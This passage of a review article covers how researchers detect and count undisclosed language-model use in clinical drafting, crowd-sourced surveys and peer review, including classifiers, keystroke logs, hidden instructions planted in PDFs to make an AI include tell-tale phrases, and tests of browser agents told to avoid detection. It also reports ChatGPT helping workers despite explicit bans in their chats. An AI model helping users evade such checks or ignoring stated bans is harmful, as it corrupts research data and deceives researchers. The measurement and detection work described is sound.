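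The first result agrees with the experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, in which people with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong answers. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to check less. They may trust it most on easy tasks, where a quick look is enough. The sample also includes only people who already use AI at work, so it leaves out those who tried it and gave up.

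A more basic weakness of self-reports is that people who skip a check don't find out what it would have revealed, so they can't say whether skipping it was a mistake. They may also misjudge how the tool affects their work. Hu and colleagues report that in the deployment with a 12% rate of use, more than 90% of the nurses believed the drafts improved efficiency. Clinicians in another pilot had lower scores for workload and exhaustion after they got the drafts, but the logs recorded no change in how long they took to read or answer messages. The relief may well be real, since a task can feel easier even when it takes just as long.

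### Why field and laboratory results differ

In the simulation with 20 primary-care doctors, most failed to deal adequately with errors in drafted replies, whereas clinicians at work seldom use the drafts. These findings are compatible because the doctors in the simulation had to work from a draft every time, while clinicians at work can start from a blank reply.

Suppose that 6% of drafts contain a serious error, and that doctors miss two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they edit. If they must start from the draft every time, 4 errors per 100 messages reach patients. If they start from it 20% of the time, 0.8 do (6 × 0.2 × 2/3), and fewer still if they avoid the bad drafts. Now suppose that better models cut the error rate to 2% and doctors use 60% of the drafts. Then 0.8 errors per 100 messages still reach patients, because the extra use cancels out the improvement. Low use today therefore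 isn't evidence that doctors will check carefully once the drafts get better.

Responsibility for the result probably matters too. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong emissions figure loses at most the chance of a small bonus, but a doctor who sends a wrong answer may harm a patient. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes physicians who reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but didn't report saving time. The paper attributes this to accountability, since the physicians still had to verify everything. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of physicians with less responsibility. Teaching assistants and doctors also differ from crowd workers in what they know, which may explain as much of the difference between the groups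 as accountability does.

The biggest obstacle is that field researchers usually don't know the right answers. The 8.3% could mean that the drafts were good and the physicians checked them thoroughly, or that the physicians let mistakes through. A hospital can't safely plant errors in messages to real patients, but it could have other clinicians review a random sample of sent replies without telling them which had started from a draft. That would show whether those replies contain more errors than the ones clinicians write themselves.

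## Detecting and counting model use that workers do not report

When a worker consults a chatbot privately, her employer has no log of what it suggested. Researchers have to infer the use from her answer, from how she entered it, or from what she admits.

People trying to detect unreported model use also have to decide which kinds of use to look for. A worker may write her own answer and ask a chatbot to translate it or tidy the wording. She may paste the question into a chatbot and submit the reply. Or she may hand the whole job to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, read the pages, tick the boxes and write the text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places these uses on a scale of increasing automation with no clear cutoffs. The damage varies a good deal along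 that scale. A translated answer still gives the worker's own opinion, but a pasted reply may not give anyone's, and a person with an agent can take many surveys at once. Most detection methods work well for only part of the scale.

### Classifying the text

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples of human and machine writing to estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a new text. In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues built one for their summarizing task on Mechanical Turk, because general-purpose detectors did badly on it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only 6 of 10 summaries they had made with ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own classifier on the 16 original abstracts, 128 summaries that people had written for the older "telephone effect" experiment, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote when given the workers' instructions. It correctly classified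 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

The researchers then collected 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 summaries (46%) at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance. The estimate of 33–46% comes from these two cutoffs and doesn't include sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the 50% cutoff and 20% to 45% for the 98% cutoff.

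The 99% figure may also overstate how well the classifier works. The researchers produced the test summaries by prompting ChatGPT themselves, while workers may have used other prompts or models, or edited the output. Classifiers tend to do much worse on text unlike their training examples. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, conclude from later research that nobody can yet reliably tell authentic crowdsourced text from text written with a model's help. Text that a person and a model wrote together is the hardest to identify. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), which tested both human readers and automatic detectors, warns platforms not to rely on the detectors.

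False alarms may become more common too. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT. If people start to write like chatbots, a classifier will have fewer differences to use in telling human text from chatbot text.

### Logging keystrokes and pastes

A script on the page can count a worker's keystrokes and record when she copies or pastes. If she submits a 100-word answer after 12 keystrokes, she didn't type it there. Unlike a classifier's output, this evidence doesn't depend on how the text reads, so model use is no harder to detect when the model writes more naturally.

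A log shows whether a worker typed or pasted text, but not who wrote it. Workers pasted something in 41 of the 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk, often because they had copied phrases or the entire abstract to rework. Counting every summary with pasted text as model use would have put the rate at 89%.

Veselovsky and colleagues therefore used the logs to check their classifier. At the strict cutoff, it labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. This is only weak evidence that it rarely flags human writing, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human texts would still get all five right 17% of the time. For the pasted summaries, they measured the longest passage that each one shared with the abstract. In 13 summaries this passage was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere other than the abstract.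 The classifier had flagged 10 of these 13. The other three could be ChatGPT summaries that it missed, or summaries that workers wrote themselves in a word processor and then pasted.

A pilot study that Rilla and colleagues ran on Prolific has the same ambiguity. They tracked copying and pasting on a page with one open-ended question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Some of the answers were plainly a chatbot's, including abstract summaries of all the instructions so far. Elsewhere in the paper, they write of "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". If they mean this pilot, the count doesn't support the claim, because it also includes participants who copied the question to look up a word or cut and pasted their own sentences.

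In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste anyway. They also used reCAPTCHA v3, which estimates from behavior whether a visitor is human, and it gave 2.7% a suspicious score. Another check caught 16 people following an instruction hidden from human readers. Only 2 of them had suspicious reCAPTCHA scores, so the tests mostly caught different people. A few participants passed every check but still submitted identical nonsense.

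*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) reports a more careful count, based on keystroke logs from 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer by hand to see whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers they could not have typed, even though the studies included measures to deter this.

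The preprint described these as "AI-assisted responses". The published version also allows for other kinds of outsourcing, which is right, because keystrokes can't distinguish a chatbot's answer from a friend's or a website's. The suspected participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than everyone else, but answered the questionnaire scales less consistently. That would fit people who give the difficult questions to a chatbot and click through the rest without much thought. The suspected participants were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

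In the study's simulations, undetected cheating at this level shrank the effects an experiment could observe by 10% and raised the number of participants it needed by up to 30%. In an experiment that compares two groups, if 9% of the people in each group give answers that don't depend on their group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to 91% of its true size. The sample needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, and 1 / 0.91² = 1.21, so the experiment needs 21% more people even before allowing for any extra scatter in the answers.

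Keystroke logs also miss influence that leaves no trace in the answer box, such as when a worker takes an argument from a chatbot and types it in her own words. They intrude on workers' privacy, too. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only patterns of input, such as typing versus pasting, and never anything sensitive.

### Asking workers, timing them and finding leftover text

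Asking people is the cheapest method, and the only one that reveals why they used a model. Stanford's business school describes a survey of Prolific participants in which about two-thirds had never used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, about a quarter sometimes did, and fewer than 10% did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, which is closer to translation than to handing the task to the model.

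These answers cover whether people have ever used a model, so they don't give the share of responses in any one study that came from one. They probably also understate use, since many of those who abstained described it as cheating, and people who think others see it that way have a reason not to admit it. When Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about workers' use of AI, nine admitted to using generative AI themselves for parts of the questionnaire, although nobody had asked them not to.

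Of those 155 researchers, 100 had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 of the 100 had at some point noticed model use in their data, though this doesn't show how many workers used a model. Of the 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. Speed is a poor test for model use, because a worker has to copy the question, wait, read the reply and paste it back. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that suspected users were no faster than other people. Speed does identify people who aren't trying, which is reason enough to leave out their answers.

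Leftover chatbot text is much stronger evidence of model use than writing style is. One answer Rilla and colleagues received contained the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed markup, the symbols that chatbots use to format headings and bold type. Such traces produce few false alarms, but only workers who don't reread their answers leave them, so counting them gives a minimum estimate of model use. Another 28 of the 44 relied on an "AI-like" writing style, which is closer to guesswork.

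### From flagged answers to a prevalence

Suppose a share p of workers used a model. A detector flags a share s of them, its detection rate, and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, its false-alarm rate. The total share it flags is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of workers who use a model (s = 0.90) and 5% of those who don't (f = 0.05). If it flags 30% of all workers, the estimated prevalence is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%. The correction is small because the missed users and the false alarms nearly cancel out. When few workers use a model, false alarms far outnumber missed users. If the same detector flags 6% of workers, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%, so the raw figure is about five times the corrected one.

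The formula needs good values for s and f, and most researchers don't have them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They had 211 people take a survey in person, so that they knew a human was answering, and had several AI agents take the same survey. On some of the 12 tests, more than 16% of the verified humans failed. A researcher who used those tests without a human baseline could have counted people who failed a difficult question as bots.

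Zhang and colleagues kept the five best tests, including checks of typing patterns, answers that show more knowledge than a person would have, and reactions to hidden instructions. Only 2.4% of verified humans failed any of the tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. Across seven online platforms, the share who failed ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Correcting for the false-positive rate (f = 0.024) and assuming the tests detect all AI use (s = 1) gives 3.7% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

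Both inputs are debatable. One commercial agent that worked with a person's help failed only 67% of the time, and using s = 0.67 raises the Mechanical Turk estimate to 60%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the false-alarm rate could be higher at home than in a room with a research assistant, because people at home look things up and paste text. The 2.4% false-alarm rate also represents just five people. If the true rate were 5%, the estimate for Prolific would drop from 3.7% to about 1%.

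The correction helps little when the detector is weak. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* examined a California survey with 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one and found that a search for duplicate internet addresses caught one fraudulent record in ten. If a check for model use caught 10% of users and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, s − f would be 0.05. Each extra percentage point of flagged workers would then raise the estimate by 20 percentage points.

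### Why a useful detector can be unfair to individuals

Suppose a detector catches 90% of workers who use a model and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 50 out of 1,000 workers used a model, the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 47 or 48 of the 950 who did their own work, so about half of the people it flags did not use a model.

If 29% of workers had used a model, only about 12% of those flagged would be innocent. So the same flag is much stronger evidence on a platform where model use is common than on one where it is rare. An estimate of prevalence doesn't have this problem, because the formula subtracts the expected number of false alarms, which doesn't require knowing which workers were wrongly flagged.

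Velutharambath and colleagues report that of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. A rejection can also lower the approval rating that platforms and researchers use to decide who gets future work. Leaving a doubtful answer out of the analysis does the worker much less harm, but it removes about 5% of the study's honest answers and could bias the results if the people flagged differ from the rest.

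Requiring two tests to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. Two such detectors would together catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of users and wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of others. At a true rate of 5%, only about 1 in 18 flagged workers would not have used a model. In practice the errors are often related. Someone writing in her second language, for example, may draft her answer in another program and run a grammar checker over it, which could set off both a paste log and a text classifier. Zhang and colleagues instead counted anyone who failed at least one test, which catches more agents but also produces more false alarms.

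A check that finds no AI use doesn't prove that the worker worked independently either, because determined users can evade every known detection method. However, the one agent that Zhang and colleagues failed to detect cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

### Why the estimates run from under 1% to 46%

The lowest estimate comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering 5,200 survey responses from 10 platforms. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, and about 16% of the remaining 400 or so, which came from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and created the tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, and that the academic authors say the company didn't pay them.

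Retraction Watch describes the flagged responses as containing text that a human probably didn't write. That description can mislead, because the tool checks for an agent operating the browser, not for a person pasting in ChatGPT's answers. The preprint treats such pasting separately and finds evidence of it, especially on open-ended or difficult questions.

In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, an article on Prolific's website by the preprint's lead author, also claims 100% accuracy in internal tests. Agents outside the trial may be harder to catch, but even if the tool missed half of them, a flagged share below 1% would mean a true share below 2%. The conclusion would be badly wrong only if the tool missed nearly all agents, which outsiders can't rule out. Sean Westwood,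 a political scientist who had shown that an agent could pass the usual survey checks, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the result because Prolific hasn't given external researchers access to the tool. He also pointed to Prolific's financial stake. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, notes more broadly that nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures against people trying to beat them.

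The best independent check comes from Zhang and colleagues, who are university researchers. The 6.0% rate they found on Prolific didn't differ significantly from the 2.4% rate among verified humans, and their typing test, which no verified human failed, flagged only 1.5% of Prolific participants. Prolific's claim that agents are rare on its platform therefore looks about right. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, take the same data as evidence that agents are "already corrupting" the surveys that societies use to observe themselves. That concern is fair for Mechanical Turk but overstated for Prolific.

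| Source | Platform and date | Task | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarizing an abstract | Text that a classifier attributes to ChatGPT | 33–46% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 or earlier | One open-ended question | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| Stanford GSB | Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | People who say they have ever used a model | About a third |
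| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Written answers in three studies | Answers the person could not have typed | About 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six platforms other than Mechanical Turk | Survey | Failing any of five tests for agents | 6–20% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Nine platforms other than Mechanical Turk | Survey | Agents | 1% or less |

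Estimates of unreported model use vary mostly because studies define it differently. The figures for Prolific alone run from about 1% to 45%, and they could all be correct, because few people there deploy an agent, more submit text they didn't type, and many more copy or paste something. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that warnings about survey contamination confuse agents with people who get help on a few answers. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but they are right about this. They also argue that a count taken without routine countermeasures will be higher than most researchers would see.

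The platform also matters a great deal. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Estimates for Mechanical Turk also differ between studies, with 41% failing the tests by Zhang and colleagues against 11–16% in the Prolific-funded study, which recruited only people with high approval ratings. That study's researchers also think that most of what they caught on Mechanical Turk was older scripted bots, because the flagged responses were poor, while chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Mechanical Turk has since announced that it will stop accepting new customers from the end of July 2026, so its figures will matter less in future.

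The 2023 summarizing task was also unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, because it was tedious and its instructions worked unchanged as a prompt. A multiple-choice survey leaves a worker much less to delegate. The effect of a study's date is the hardest to assess, because chatbots have become better and more familiar since 2023, which should increase their use, but platforms have also added checks. None of the later studies in the table repeated the summarizing task with the same classifier, so they don't show which effect has been stronger.

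A researcher planning to collect written answers on Prolific would do better to plan for about the 9% than the 1%, because a pasted answer spoils her data whether or not an agent pasted it. She can log input on her own task, test the detector on people she has watched at work, and use the results to correct her count.

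## Experiments that ask workers not to use a model

The easiest way to reduce unreported model use is to ask workers not to use a model, and many researchers already do this. Velutharambath and colleagues heard from 31 researchers who had taken precautions and still noticed model use in their data. About two-thirds of them had included a warning, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. The warnings may still have reduced model use, since nobody knows how many workers would have used a model without one. To find out, a researcher has to vary the instructions at random.

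Veselovsky and colleagues did so on Prolific in July 2023. They gave 720 workers the same summarizing task that they had used on Mechanical Turk, with one of three versions of the instructions:

- No request. The researchers wrote that they expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them.
- An indirect request. They asked for the "best human generated responses possible" and for a summary in the worker's own words, without mentioning AI.
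- A direct request. They told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and added that "we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools".

They also varied the page. Some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, which they couldn't copy into a chatbot as text, and some saw a page with copying and pasting disabled. This made nine groups of about 80 people. The preprint by Veselovsky and colleagues gives the share of model use that their text classifier estimated in each group:

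| | Ordinary text | Image | No copying or pasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On the ordinary page, the direct request lowered estimated use by 3.6 points, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. Averaging across the three kinds of page gives a more precise estimate, because it compares groups of about 240. On average, estimated use was 24.4% with no request, 22.5% with the indirect request and 18.6% with the direct one, so the direct request lowered use by about six points, or a quarter. The image and the block on pasting each lowered it by seven or eight points. Combining the direct request with either one lowered use from 27.6% to about 16%, a reduction of 42%.

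In the researchers' regression, the direct request and both hurdles had significant effects, but the indirect request did not (p = 0.38). The trial showed no sign that a warning gives workers the idea of using a model, as Velutharambath and colleagues worry it may.

The direct request included a threat of monitoring, so a polite request without one might be less effective. The hurdles probably worked by making the chatbot less convenient. Workers who admitted using AI finished the task in 22% less time than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant on pages with a hurdle.

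The classifier's mistakes could bias these effects in either direction. If it wrongly flags 5% of human summaries in every group and misses no AI ones, true use fell by slightly more than half with a request and an image, from about 24% to 11%. But workers who expect monitoring may edit a chatbot's text more heavily, in which case the classifier would miss more of it and the true reduction would be smaller than measured.

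### Fewer users or fewer admissions?

After the task, the researchers asked workers whether they had used AI. They promised that the answer would not affect anybody's pay or Prolific account. These are the shares who said yes:

| | Ordinary text | Image | No copying or pasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 15.8% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| Indirect request | 13.2% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Direct request | 3.0% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

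On the ordinary page, the direct request cut admissions of ChatGPT use by 81%, but the classifier's estimate of use fell by only 13%. Many workers probably used ChatGPT anyway and didn't admit it. A researcher relying only on self-reports would have concluded that the request was very effective.

On the page with pasting disabled, however, more people admitted use after the direct request than without it. Each group had only about 80 members, so 3.0% is two or three people and 9.1% is about seven. Averaged across the three pages, admissions fell from 10.4% to 6.2%, a 40% reduction, compared with 24% by the classifier's estimate. A ban probably makes people less willing to admit use, but the trial is too small to show how much less.

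Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for two strict signs of model use. One was finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80 could. The other was pasting text that ended in four blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when someone copied an answer in a certain way. Only 11 of the 31 workers with such signs admitted using AI. That figure combines all nine groups, including workers who had received no request, so it shows that people underreport model use in general, not that bans make them do so.

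Other researchers have found large gaps too. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), 13 of 208 people admitted that they had used a tool like ChatGPT to help write image descriptions. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether a detector would classify any of their descriptions as AI-generated, and 29 people expected it to. (Some of the extra 16 may have written everything themselves but distrusted the detector.)

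The largest comparison comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked about 500 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the platform, and 11% said yes. Another 2,000 workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some lists included a statement about using AI, so the difference in average count between lists with and without it gives the share of workers who had used AI, without identifying any of them. This method gave 14%, which was not reliably higher than the 11% from the direct question.

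Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68% had used it on a Prolific study. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they behaved like the people who donated their histories, at least 43% of all workers had used ChatGPT on a study, three times the estimate from either kind of question. Dishonesty may explain only part of this gap. Many people may have forgotten, because the donors had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each and a single exchange with ChatGPT was enough to count. Either way, changes in self-reports are poor evidence that a ban has worked.

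### What a ban costs

A ban also affects people who would never have used a model. Veselovsky and colleagues marked the key terms for patients, treatment and outcomes in each abstract and counted how many appeared in the summary. An earlier study had found that this count agreed well with people's ratings of quality. The direct request lowered the count by 5.8% (p = 0.003), and the result was similar among summaries that the classifier judged to be human-written.

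Part of such a drop is expected, because summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the key terms, while the others kept 31%. But if a ban replaces six AI summaries in every hundred with human ones, the average falls by only 0.06 × 9, or about half a percentage point. Most of the drop must therefore come from people writing differently.

The researchers suspect that workers who read the ban became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. That seems plausible, since workers who know that the employer is looking for cheats may worry that copied phrases will look suspicious. If so, the summaries were not necessarily worse, because the measure does not count good paraphrases. Still, the ban is a problem for a researcher who wants to learn how people naturally condense a text, because it changes their behavior even as it protects the data from ChatGPT.

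Whether that is a good trade depends on how many workers would use a model without the ban. On the summarizing task, a request plus a hurdle kept AI out of about 12 summaries in every 100. Most online work has far less to gain. Sehgal and colleagues found signs of ChatGPT's help in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions they examined, so a ban that removed a quarter of it would protect one submission in 400. (That 1% is an average over studies of every kind, including multiple-choice surveys, and it leaves out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the donors used as well.)

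In the same records, 21 workers, or 5% of the total, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%, a bigger reduction than any combination of requests and hurdles achieved in the 2023 trial. Sehgal and colleagues identified these workers by reading their chat histories, which an employer can't do, but a platform that kept records of suspicious behavior across many studies might find some of them. Instructions go to every worker, and nobody has tested whether habitual users are the ones who follow them.

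### A later test on two platforms

Xu and Malkin tried similar measures in July and August 2025 in a survey about privacy and delivery drones, which they presented at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. To detect AI use, they looked mainly for people who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and they also counted anyone who admitted using AI. Without any countermeasure, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

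On a page shown to another 50 people on Prolific, the researchers explained that their research needed "real opinions of real people" and asked participants not to use AI tools. Participants then had to either agree or state that they couldn't guarantee it. The number of suspected AI users fell from four to zero.

Xu and Malkin report that this difference is far from significant (p = 0.970). They adjusted the p-value for all the other comparisons in the paper, which makes the result look weaker than it is. Without the adjustment, it would be about 0.12, which is still inconclusive. Another 50 people took a longer version of the survey without any request, and only one was suspected of using a model. The 8% may therefore have been high by chance, and a true rate of about 6% could still produce zero cases in 50. With so little model use to begin with, a much larger experiment would be needed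 to show that the request works.

On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin instead disabled copying and pasting for 51 people, and at least 27.5% of them still seemed to have used a model. That figure isn't comparable with the 84% in the other group, because the researchers could no longer use pasting as evidence and had to look for other signs, which miss more cases. The share who admitted using AI was measured in both groups, and it fell only from 39% to 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 14% of the answers arrived without keystroke data, so the people who gave them had probably switched off the script that was supposed to block pasting.

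The answers were also poor. Of those who couldn't paste, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to a question about how companies should handle data. Xu and Malkin conclude that disabling pasting can reduce model use without improving the data, and they advise against it for now. If workers who only want the payment can't paste, they will look for the next quickest answer, which may be a single word.

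For the researcher, though, an answer like "traffic jam" may do less harm than a fluent paragraph from a chatbot. She can see at once that "traffic jam" is worthless and leave it out, while the chatbot's paragraph may end up in her results. Disabling pasting could therefore improve the data that remain after cleaning, even if it makes the raw data look worse. But it also removes the best evidence for catching dishonest workers, which is a drawback on a platform where most people are honest.

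Xu and Malkin didn't test the request on Mechanical Turk or block pasting on Prolific, so we can't tell from their results which works better. The gap between the two platforms is also much larger than the effect of any instruction tested so far.

### Reasons, pledges and pay

Advice to researchers often goes further than this evidence. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* recommends telling people not to use AI and explaining why, and claims that "explicit, reasoned instructions" lowered use from 10.9% to 7.1% in the 2023 trial. Those numbers come from the strict signs, which identified about nine people in one group and six in the other. The direct request in that trial threatened monitoring but gave no reason. Prolific adds that combining an image with disabled pasting nearly halved use, but no group in the trial had both, and the reduction came from combining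 a direct request with one of those hurdles.

Researchers also cite the trial's result in support of measures it didn't include. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) describes a privacy study with 44 participants that disabled pasting and asked people to commit to not using a chatbot, because such techniques were said to cut suspected use by 50%. That figure comes from the 2023 trial, which didn't ask for a commitment. The privacy study also told people that uncertain answers were acceptable. This is sensible because it removes one reason to consult a chatbot, but the study didn't test whether it helped.

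Explaining the reason for the request may well be worthwhile, since some workers think they are doing the researcher a favor by submitting polished text. But Xu and Malkin combined a reason, a request and a pledge, so even a clear result would not have shown which of them mattered. *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, an undated article by Jaffe for the recruitment company CloudResearch, describes a test with three groups. Telling people not to use AI reduced its use "somewhat", and among those warned that their work could be rejected, one in 100 used it. The article gives no rates for the other two groups, so the size of either effect is unknown.

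A much larger trial is under way and due to run until the end of 2026. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to recruit about 4,000 people, mostly on Prolific, for tasks ranging from probability puzzles to summaries and data labeling. They will vary base pay, the bonus for good performance, the technical hurdles and the sanctions for using AI. The trial should show whether better pay makes people more willing to do the work themselves, which none of the completed trials tested. It will be less informative about instructions, because everyone who receives the moral appeal also faces a financial penalty.

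### When the assistant is in the browser

Together, the trials suggest that a direct request stops perhaps a quarter of the people who would otherwise paste a tedious writing task into a chatbot. This estimate comes from one task on one platform in 2023, and the true effect of a request without monitoring could be close to zero. The hurdles have become outdated even faster. Veselovsky and colleagues noted that ChatGPT became able to read images while they were writing up their results, so a worker can now give it a screenshot of the abstract. Other tools had begun to let people call up a model by selecting text on the page, without copying it.

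Browser agents change the situation more, because the software itself now reads the instructions. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents take their survey 30 times in each of three versions. They varied the prompt, which was sometimes a plain order to fill out the survey and sometimes included an opinion to express or an instruction to avoid detection. The agents completed the survey this often:

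| Survey version | Claude | Perplexity | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Request and pledge | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request affected the agents far more than any request has affected people. Claude always refused to continue, and in each of the seven surveys Perplexity completed, Perplexity chose the option that it could not guarantee to work without AI. Disabling pasting stopped Perplexity but not Claude, because only Perplexity enters text by pasting. When asked in the survey, both agents nearly always disclosed that they were AI. Ordering them to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the survey.

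Ordinary chatbots seem less strict. Sehgal and colleagues found 61 submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer even though the worker's chat with it included an explicit ban on AI. Researchers decided whether to pay for 60 of these and paid for all of them. The records can't be used to estimate how often workers break such bans, because Sehgal and colleagues could see a ban only if it appeared in the chat.

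Agents may not keep refusing when a study bans AI. Xu and Malkin tested only a few simple prompts on early versions, and a determined worker could write a more effective prompt or choose an agent that refuses less often. An assistant can also refuse only if the ban is included in the text it receives. If a worker reads the opening page herself and opens the assistant three pages later for one difficult question, that text may not include the ban. Prolific advises repeating the instruction before important free-text questions to remind participants, which would also put it where the assistant could read it.

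## Written rules in force and what happened under them

A crowd worker who ignores a request not to use a language model usually risks one small payment, while a peer reviewer who breaks a ban can have their own paper rejected. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned many of its reviewers from using language models, hid a test for model use in the papers they reviewed, and rejected the failing reviewers' own papers. This is a much larger loss, because in computer science a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article.

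ICML banned language models for all its reviewers in 2025. The organizers then surveyed past reviewers. In one survey with 74 responses, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use models, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Because reviewers were divided, the organizers wrote two policies for 2026. The conservative policy prohibited models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

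Authors who wanted to keep models away from their own paper could insist on reviewers under the ban, but they had to be willing to follow it as reviewers themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of the 16,824 reviewers who gave a preference wanted the ban, 34% wanted the permissive policy and 50% accepted either. Several of these researchers also ran the conference. The organizers put nobody who had asked for the permissive policy under the ban, so everyone it covered had chosen or accepted it, except 486 reviewers who joined late and had to follow it. The organizers had hoped that opting in would make reviewers more willing to comply.

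### How the hidden test worked

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe the test:

1. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF that a model could read but a person wouldn't see. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched each review for the two phrases that belonged to its paper, and a person checked every match.

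A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would therefore submit both phrases without knowing they meant anything.

False alarms were rare because the organizers chose the phrases at random. If an honest review contains seven of the dictionary's phrases, the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among those seven is about (7 / 170,000)², or one in 590 million. Reviewers under the ban wrote about 53,000 reviews, so the chance of even one false match would be about one in 11,000. The organizers' own figure is one in 10,000. No text classifier can offer such a guarantee, because it may flag every review by someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. That person is no more likely than anyone else to match two random phrases.

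A reviewer who notices the hidden instruction and quotes it to complain could still be wrongly flagged, even with random phrases, so a person checked each match.

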